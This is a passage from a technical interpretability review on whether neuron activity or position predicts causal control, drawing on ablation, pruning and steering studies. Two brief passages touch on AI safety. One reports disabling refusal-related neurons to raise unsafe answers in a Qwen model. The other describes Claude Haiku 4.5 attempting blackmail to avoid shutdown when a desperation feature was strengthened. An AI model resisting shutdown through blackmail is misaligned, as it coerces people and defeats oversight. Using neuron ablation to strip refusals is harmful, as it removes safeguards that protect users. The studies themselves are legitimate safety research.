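They set all the neurons in one group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. If it fell from first to fourth, for example, the score was 3.

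In all four networks, ablating the group of neurons with the highest selectivity and highest activity did the most damage. In AlexNet, it usually did far more damage than ablating neighbouring groups. Ablating this group in one layer pushed the correct answer down the network's ranking by almost 300 places for images of bookcases, though the drop never exceeded 60 places for images of juncos, a type of bird. Other groups also mattered in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, and in MobileNetV2 these included highly active groups in general.

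Hayne and colleagues argue that previous studies missed this pattern because they ranked neurons by selectivity alone or combined neurons from different layers. Ranking by selectivity groups very active neurons with barely active ones, so the strong effects of the very active neurons are averaged with the weak effects of the rest.

The result is good evidence that activity helps to predict damage within a layer, although zero ablation makes such a relation more likely. The measure of selectivity also depends on activity, because it is a difference rather than a ratio. A neuron that averages 30 on one class and 10 on the others scores 20, while one that averages 3 and 1 scores 2. Both would score 0.5 on the index that Morcos and colleagues used.

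The experiment also distinguished the information in a group of neurons from the group's control over the network. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise a class from each group's activity. The probes did well both with neurons that responded more to the class than to others and with neurons that responded less to it. But ablating the second kind had no effect on the network's ability to recognise the class. As with LIP in the monkeys, these neurons carried information about the answer but did not seem necessary for producing it.

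### Strong and weak responses of the same neuron

Activity can also be compared with control across inputs rather than across neurons. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) asked whether a neuron has most of its effect on the images that activate it most strongly. They zero-ablated the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured the change in accuracy and loss on each ImageNet validation image. For each channel, they sorted the images by how strongly they activated it and added up the absolute values of the changes.

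The table gives the share of a channel's total effect that comes from its most activating images.

| Images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 10% of images that activate a channel most strongly account for 31.4% of its effect, about three times the share expected if activity made no difference. Activity therefore helps predict when a channel matters, but most of the effect comes from images that activate it less strongly. This is a problem for methods that label a neuron using only its strongest responses. One such method uses the 15 most activating images, which account for less than 0.3% of the average channel's effect.

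The relation is much stronger in the last group of layers than in the first layer, where the top 10% of images account for only 12.4% of the effect. This is consistent with the suggestion by Fakhar and colleagues that each further layer of processing weakens the link between activity and contribution, since a signal from the first layer passes through the most layers before reaching the output. A simpler possible explanation is that channels in the first layer typically detect edges and colours, which occur in almost every photograph, so their average activity may not vary enough between images to predict much.

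## Testing activity and position in language models

The best evidence that activity predicts control in language models comes from the pruning test by Tigges and colleagues. But they compared each neuron only with others in the same layer, which reveals little about the effect of position. Other researchers have come closer to testing position by perturbing every neuron equally or by moving a neuron's output to a different layer.

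### Keeping only the strongest activations

In every layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a router selects a few experts for each token, with 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest activations in each layer for each token and set the other 3,776 to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%.

They also found that neurons have most of their downstream influence when their activity is extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This is good evidence that activity matters, because a neuron's position is the same whether it fires strongly or weakly.

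Two features of the pruning test favour activity, however. A neuron adds its activity times its write vector to the residual stream, so if the write vectors have similar lengths, each of the least active neurons necessarily changes the stream least. Activity also varies from token to token, so the test can keep different neurons for each token, while a ranking by position would always keep the same 320. A stricter test would repeat the pruning with 320 neurons chosen by activity times downstream gain, and check whether the loss rises less than when they are chosen by activity alone.

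inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the test to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their experts on each token, and 17 were dense models, which use all their neurons. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, inneratom-ai fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest model in each dense family.

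| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed more neurons to preserve all of their predictions, but a smaller share of the total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, still nearly three times the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. A single behaviour can depend on far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues found that on the order of 100 were enough to control subject-verb agreement.

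The 7.8% figure also leaves out the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues didn't prune. If those neurons are included, the pruned model keeps about 18% of the neurons that are active on each token.

Part of the difference between expert and dense neurons may come from the router. Expert neurons looked unusually selective because their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. But in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, so much of the selectivity came from sorting the tokens. This explanation may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

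### Why ranking within a layer leaves depth untested

Suppose a model has two layers of four neurons, and an experimenter wants to keep the most active half of the eight.

| Layer | Activities | Kept when ranked within layers | Kept when ranked together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 | None |
| 2 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 30, 40 | 10, 20, 30, 40 |

Ranking neurons by activity within each layer doesn't compare neurons in layer 1 with those in layer 2, so it keeps the same four neurons whether a unit of activity in layer 1 affects the output as much as a unit in layer 2 or 100 times as much. A small rise in loss therefore shows that activity is a good guide to control within each layer, but not whether neurons at one depth have more control than those at another.

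Ranking all the neurons together compares them across layers, but here it removes all of layer 1. Amjad and colleagues saw almost the same result in image classifiers, where it severely damaged the network.

When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B together, the model needed 12% of them, instead of 18%, to keep the rise in loss within the same limit. If this ranking pooled the layers, some of the reduction could come from keeping more neurons at some depths than at others. But the ranking also allowed the shared expert to be pruned, which could explain the reduction without any difference between layers.

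A direct test of depth would keep 160 neurons in one layer and 320 in every other layer. Repeating this for each layer would show where losing 160 neurons does the most damage.

### Activity that reveals the task

A unit whose activity reveals what a model is doing isn't necessarily the unit that makes the model do it. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, gave five language models short records containing a website's domain name and IP address, then asked for one of the two. Using ablation, they picked out between one and nine attention heads per model that were important for this task. They then ranked the units in those heads in two ways. (A unit here is one entry of a head's output, not an MLP neuron.)

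- The causal ranking used the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer when they set a unit to zero.
- The other ranking used information gain, which is how much a unit's activity reveals about whether the prompt asks about a record or poses a sum.

To calculate information gain, the researchers divided each unit's activity into eight ranges and measured how much knowing the range reduced uncertainty about the type of prompt. With equal numbers of the two types, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If one type or the other made up three-quarters of the prompts in each range, 0.81 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the gain would be 0.19 bits.

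They also built a detector from the unit with the largest ablation effect and tested how well it recognised the task. The last two columns give the probability that the detector scores a random prompt of the right kind above one of the wrong kind, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Do both rankings have the same top unit? | Detector, original data | Detector, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Yes | 1.000 | 0.535 |
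| Qwen3-8B | No, but same head | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No, and different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | No, but same head | 1.000 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | No, but same head | 0.969 | 0.463 |

The rankings agreed on the top unit in only one model. In Qwen3-8B, they had to agree on the head because only one head had passed the selection. The unit with the most control in that head was hardly better at detecting the task than a random unit from the same head, which scored 0.633 on average.

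In the other four models, the top causal unit was also a good detector on the original data, so control and information were related to some extent. But on records from a different source, three of the five detectors did worse than guessing, while detectors that used whole heads scored at least 0.971.

Agreement on the single top unit is also a strict test, because two rankings that only swapped first and second place would fail it. Several units could tie for first on information gain, since no unit can reveal more than 1 bit. Kadir and colleagues suggest that several units may carry overlapping versions of the same signal, in which case ablating any one of them would understate that unit's role.

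### The clearest layer and the layer with the most control

The same question arises for whole layers. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct represent the size of numbers. Cacioli recorded each model's internal states for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 and measured the distances between those states. The distances followed the numbers' logarithms, so the states for 10 and 100 were about as far apart as those for 1 and 10. This pattern was clearest in later layers.

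To test whether the models use this information, Cacioli found the direction in the residual stream that best predicted a number's logarithm, then pushed the stream along it while a model compared two quantities. Cacioli repeated the test with ten random directions. The push had 4.1 times the effect of a random one in early layers, where the pattern was weakest, but only 1.2 times the effect in later layers, where the pattern was strongest.

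This result shows that a clear representation can have little control, but it doesn't directly test activity, because how clear a pattern is across thousands of entries is different from how strongly any one neuron fires. The later layers could also use the information in a way that pushing the state along a straight line doesn't affect. The chosen direction may also not be one the model uses. Each state has 4,096 entries and there were only 26 numbers, so some direction fitted the logarithms perfectly in every layer, whether or not the model used it.

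The models' overall behaviour also sometimes failed to match their internal representations. Both models represented durations and distances on a logarithmic scale too, but did no better than guessing when asked to compare them.

The layer where a concept is clearest can be a useful guide to where removing it has a large effect. Henry (2026), in *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, tested 17 concepts, such as negation and deception, across a range of language models. Removing a concept's direction at its clearest layer had 3.59 times the effect of removing it just outside the zone around that layer. But removing it slightly later, where the direction had stopped changing from layer to layer, worked better in 304 of 442 combinations of model and concept. In GPT-2-XL, removing the negation direction at the clearest layer left 59% of the separation between negated and ordinary text, while removing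 it one layer after the zone left 31%.

Henry's results varied with model design. The later layer was better in 73.7% of cases in models with standard attention but in only 44.1% of cases in Gemma models. Henry also measured how well the concept remained separated from its opposite, which is different from measuring which words the model chose.

A layer can also affect a model's output without carrying information about the correct answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), language models had to count repeated tokens in a list. One MLP layer wrote the same wrong answer regardless of the list's length. Setting that layer's output to zero changed the final answer, but never to the correct one.

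### Neurons that act through normalisation

Some neurons can change how confident a model is without changing which token it prefers. *Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* (2024) described neurons that alter the entropy of the model's predictions. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) then explained how such neurons work. The neurons write strongly to directions in the residual stream that have almost no direct effect on the differences between logits. This still makes the stream longer, so the final normalisation step, which divides the whole stream by a measure of its length, scales it down more.

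Suppose the stream's three entries are 4, 3 and 0. Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so dividing by the length gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0. If the model multiplies the first two scaled entries by 10 to get the logits of two tokens, those logits are 8 and 6. The first token is then about 7.4 times as probable as the second.

Now suppose a neuron adds 12 to the third entry, which no logit uses. The length becomes √(4² + 3² + 12²) = 13, and the logits fall to about 3.1 and 2.3. The first token is now only 2.2 times as probable as the second.

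This neuron would seem to have no control in a test of accuracy, because the preferred token stays the same, or in a test that held the normalisation factor fixed and measured only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. A test of loss or entropy would show that it has considerable control. Its high activity is therefore a misleading sign of control only for some behaviours. A measure of position that followed only direct connections to the logits would miss this neuron.

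### Multiplying activity by the length of the write vector

A simple way to combine activity with position is to calculate how much a neuron adds to the residual stream. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* uses the score

score = |average activity| × length of write vector

The average uses signed activity values, so a neuron that alternates between strong positive and strong negative values can score close to 0, no matter how long its write vector is.

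The next step divides each score by the total for its layer. If the neurons in one layer score 1, 1 and 2, and those in another score 100, 100 and 200, the final scores are ¼, ¼ and ½ in both layers. This removes any overall difference between layers, so the score has the same limitation as the pruning test.

The researchers used it to find neurons that help a model refuse harmful requests. In each layer, they took the top 3% of neurons on harmful requests and excluded those also in the top 3% on harmless ones. They then switched off the selected neurons in a Qwen model that processes both images and text. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 30.7% to 51.2% when the danger came mainly from the image, and from 19.6% to 58.4% when it came mainly from the text. Switching off random neurons reduced safety much less, but had a similar effect on the model's general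 abilities.

The score is therefore useful for finding neurons with control over refusals. To show that the write vector improves the selection, one would also have to switch off the same number of neurons chosen by activity alone.

In some models, the length of the write vector is hard to define. Ahmad and colleagues note that in Gemma-2-9b-it, an extra set of weights rescales what each neuron adds to the stream, so the vector stored in the MLP differs in length from the one that reaches the stream.

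The score also ignores what later layers do with the neuron's output. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a small exploratory study of the language model Gemma-2-2B, used gradients to account for this. It measured the difference in each neuron's activity between two prompts, then added some of these differences to the model's state on one prompt to move its answer towards that of the other. Many neurons had a large difference but a tiny gradient, and many others had the reverse. Adding the differences for either kind did not change the answer.

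Neurons that ranked highly on difference times gradient did so in 75% of runs. When the search covered only layers 18 to 25, near the end of the model, as few as five neurons were enough. Late neurons can therefore have strong effects on the answer, but this ranking already includes activity, so the result doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of activity.

### Keeping activity the same and changing the connections

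An experimenter can separate the two factors by editing a neuron's connections. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces a neuron's write vector v with a new one, v′. On a given input to the layer, the neuron's activity a stays the same, and the layer's output changes by

change = a × (v′ − v)

If the activity is 3 and the experimenter reverses the write vector from v to −v, the output changes by 3 × (−v − v) = −6v, although the neuron's activity stays the same. If the activity is 0, the edit has no effect. The effect therefore depends on both connections and activity, as in the product relation for linear networks.

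The edit applies to every token and can change activity in later layers, so the researchers had to check whether it affected other text. The edit also tests a connection the model didn't learn. Finding out whether connections explain the differences between a model's existing neurons requires comparing neurons that respond to the same inputs but connect to different parts of the network.

Goel and colleagues made this kind of comparison with features like the two that respond to "green". They collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group seemed to respond to similar text and promote similar words, but only one of them changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. They asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. They scored the correct feature's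 rank from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guesses would average 0.5.

| Information given about each feature | Average rank of the correct feature |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| That text, plus the words it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| That text, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when it knew what activated the features. It did better when it knew their connections, though it was still often wrong. Goel and colleagues deliberately chose features with similar descriptions, so the test shows that connections can distinguish such features, but not that activity is a poor guide in general. Their measure of connections also depends partly on activity, since it gives more weight to features that tend to be active together.

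A second example involved features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern talking about it. Strengthening that feature made the model attempt blackmail, but strengthening the others did not.

### Pushing every neuron equally hard

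The *Neuron Persona Library*, a public website, takes activity out of the comparison for all 442,368 MLP neurons of the language model Qwen3-8B. Its creators asked the model "Who are you?" while adding a multiple of one neuron's write vector to the residual stream. They set the multiple c as follows:

c = ±α × r / length of write vector

Here r is the median length of the stream after that layer, and α sets the strength of the push. The added vector therefore always has length α × r. For example, if r is 100 and α is 1, a write vector of length 2 gets a multiplier of 50 and one of length 0.5 gets a multiplier of 200, so both add a vector of length 100.

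Pushing each neuron once up and once down produced 884,736 replies. In 34,220 of them, or 3.9%, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. For example, when neuron 271 in layer 7 was pushed up, the model replied, "I am a smallpox virus." Another 35,074 replies were off topic.

The neurons' normal activity can't explain these differences, because the push doesn't depend on it. Any difference not due to the strength of the push must come from the direction of the write vector and the layer where it enters the stream. This supports the idea that position affects what a neuron can do.

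Comparing layers is harder because the pushes aren't always equally strong. The researchers started with an α of 1.25. If the reply was incoherent, they tried 1, 0.75 and then 0.5, and kept the strongest push that gave a coherent reply. A layer where strong pushes often made replies incoherent would therefore get weaker pushes, and might produce fewer personas for that reason alone. A fair comparison of depth would use results at the same α.

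There are three further limits on the results:

- They come from a single prompt. A neuron that has no effect on "Who are you?" could have a strong effect on arithmetic or on another language.
- Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, labelled the replies, and no human checked the labels.
- Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the creators processed the prompts in different batches. Clear personas were more stable, with 536 out of 580 reappearing in a test with three batch layouts.

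### Moving a neuron's output to another layer

Another way to test position is to keep a neuron's output the same and change the layer where it is added. Shone and Dunlap took what neurons added to the residual stream and added it at other layers instead. They found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted the outputs with a tool called the J-lens. Elie's *J-space, open models* describes the underlying measurement, in which one nudges the residual stream at a given layer and averages the final layer's response over many prompts. Multiplying the resulting table of average gains, J, by a neuron's write vector gives the neuron's typical effect on the final layer and on the logits of particular words. This average can miss a neuron whose effects on different inputs cancel out.

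The result of the transfer experiment is fairly unsurprising given the structure of a transformer. What a neuron writes to the residual stream at layer 10 is still there at layer 20 unless another component removes it. If the same vector meant something completely different at layer 20, the later layers would have to keep translating what earlier layers wrote.

The transfer experiment suggests that depth often has little influence on what a neuron's output means, but it doesn't show that the size of the output's effect stays the same. Neurons in later layers often cancel part of what an earlier neuron writes. If an experimenter moves the output to the last layer, no later neurons can cancel any of it, so it would promote the same word but raise that word's logit more.

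Transfer also tests only part of the effect of a neuron's position, because the neuron's activity still comes from its original layer, where it depends on what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. A neuron actually located in another layer would receive different inputs and might fire on different text.

### Why a forced push differs from natural control

A forced push shows what would happen if a neuron wrote strongly to the stream, whether or not it ever does so on ordinary text. Ablation measures the effect of the activity that the neuron actually has. In a linear network, the two can rank neurons in opposite orders:

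| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal activity | 0.1 | 5 |
| Downstream gain | 10 | 1 |
| Effect of zero ablation | 1 | 5 |
| Effect of raising activity by 5 | 50 | 5 |

Neuron A responds more to the push because of its higher gain, but B has more effect in normal use. Pushing neurons equally removes the differences in their activity, so it can show that position matters but can't rule out that activity matters too.

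In real models, a strong push also changes how later layers respond. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* describes a neuron that, within a narrow band of activity, slightly but consistently favoured names and other specific continuations over generic words, by about 0.1 to 0.15 logits. Ablation and large pushes in either direction had the opposite effect, so a strong push would have been misleading about what the neuron normally does.

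The pushes in the *Neuron Persona Library* are very large compared with what one neuron would usually write. At an α of 1.25, the added vector is 1.25 times as long as the typical stream. If it is at right angles to the stream, it makes the stream √(1 + 1.25²) = 1.6 times as long, and the next normalisation step then shrinks everything already there to 62% of its usual size. Some of the strange replies could therefore come from weakening the rest of the stream rather than from the content of the neuron's write vector.

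Forced pushes are still useful for changing a model's behaviour. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. Adding those neurons' write vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. But it is harder to change what a model recalls by altering its existing neurons. In the first part of the work, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

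An experimenter could make the two kinds of test more comparable by pushing each neuron only to activities it reaches on ordinary text, such as its 3rd and 97th percentiles. Using the same range for ablation and for transfer between layers would show how much of a neuron's control depends on its depth within its normal range of activity.
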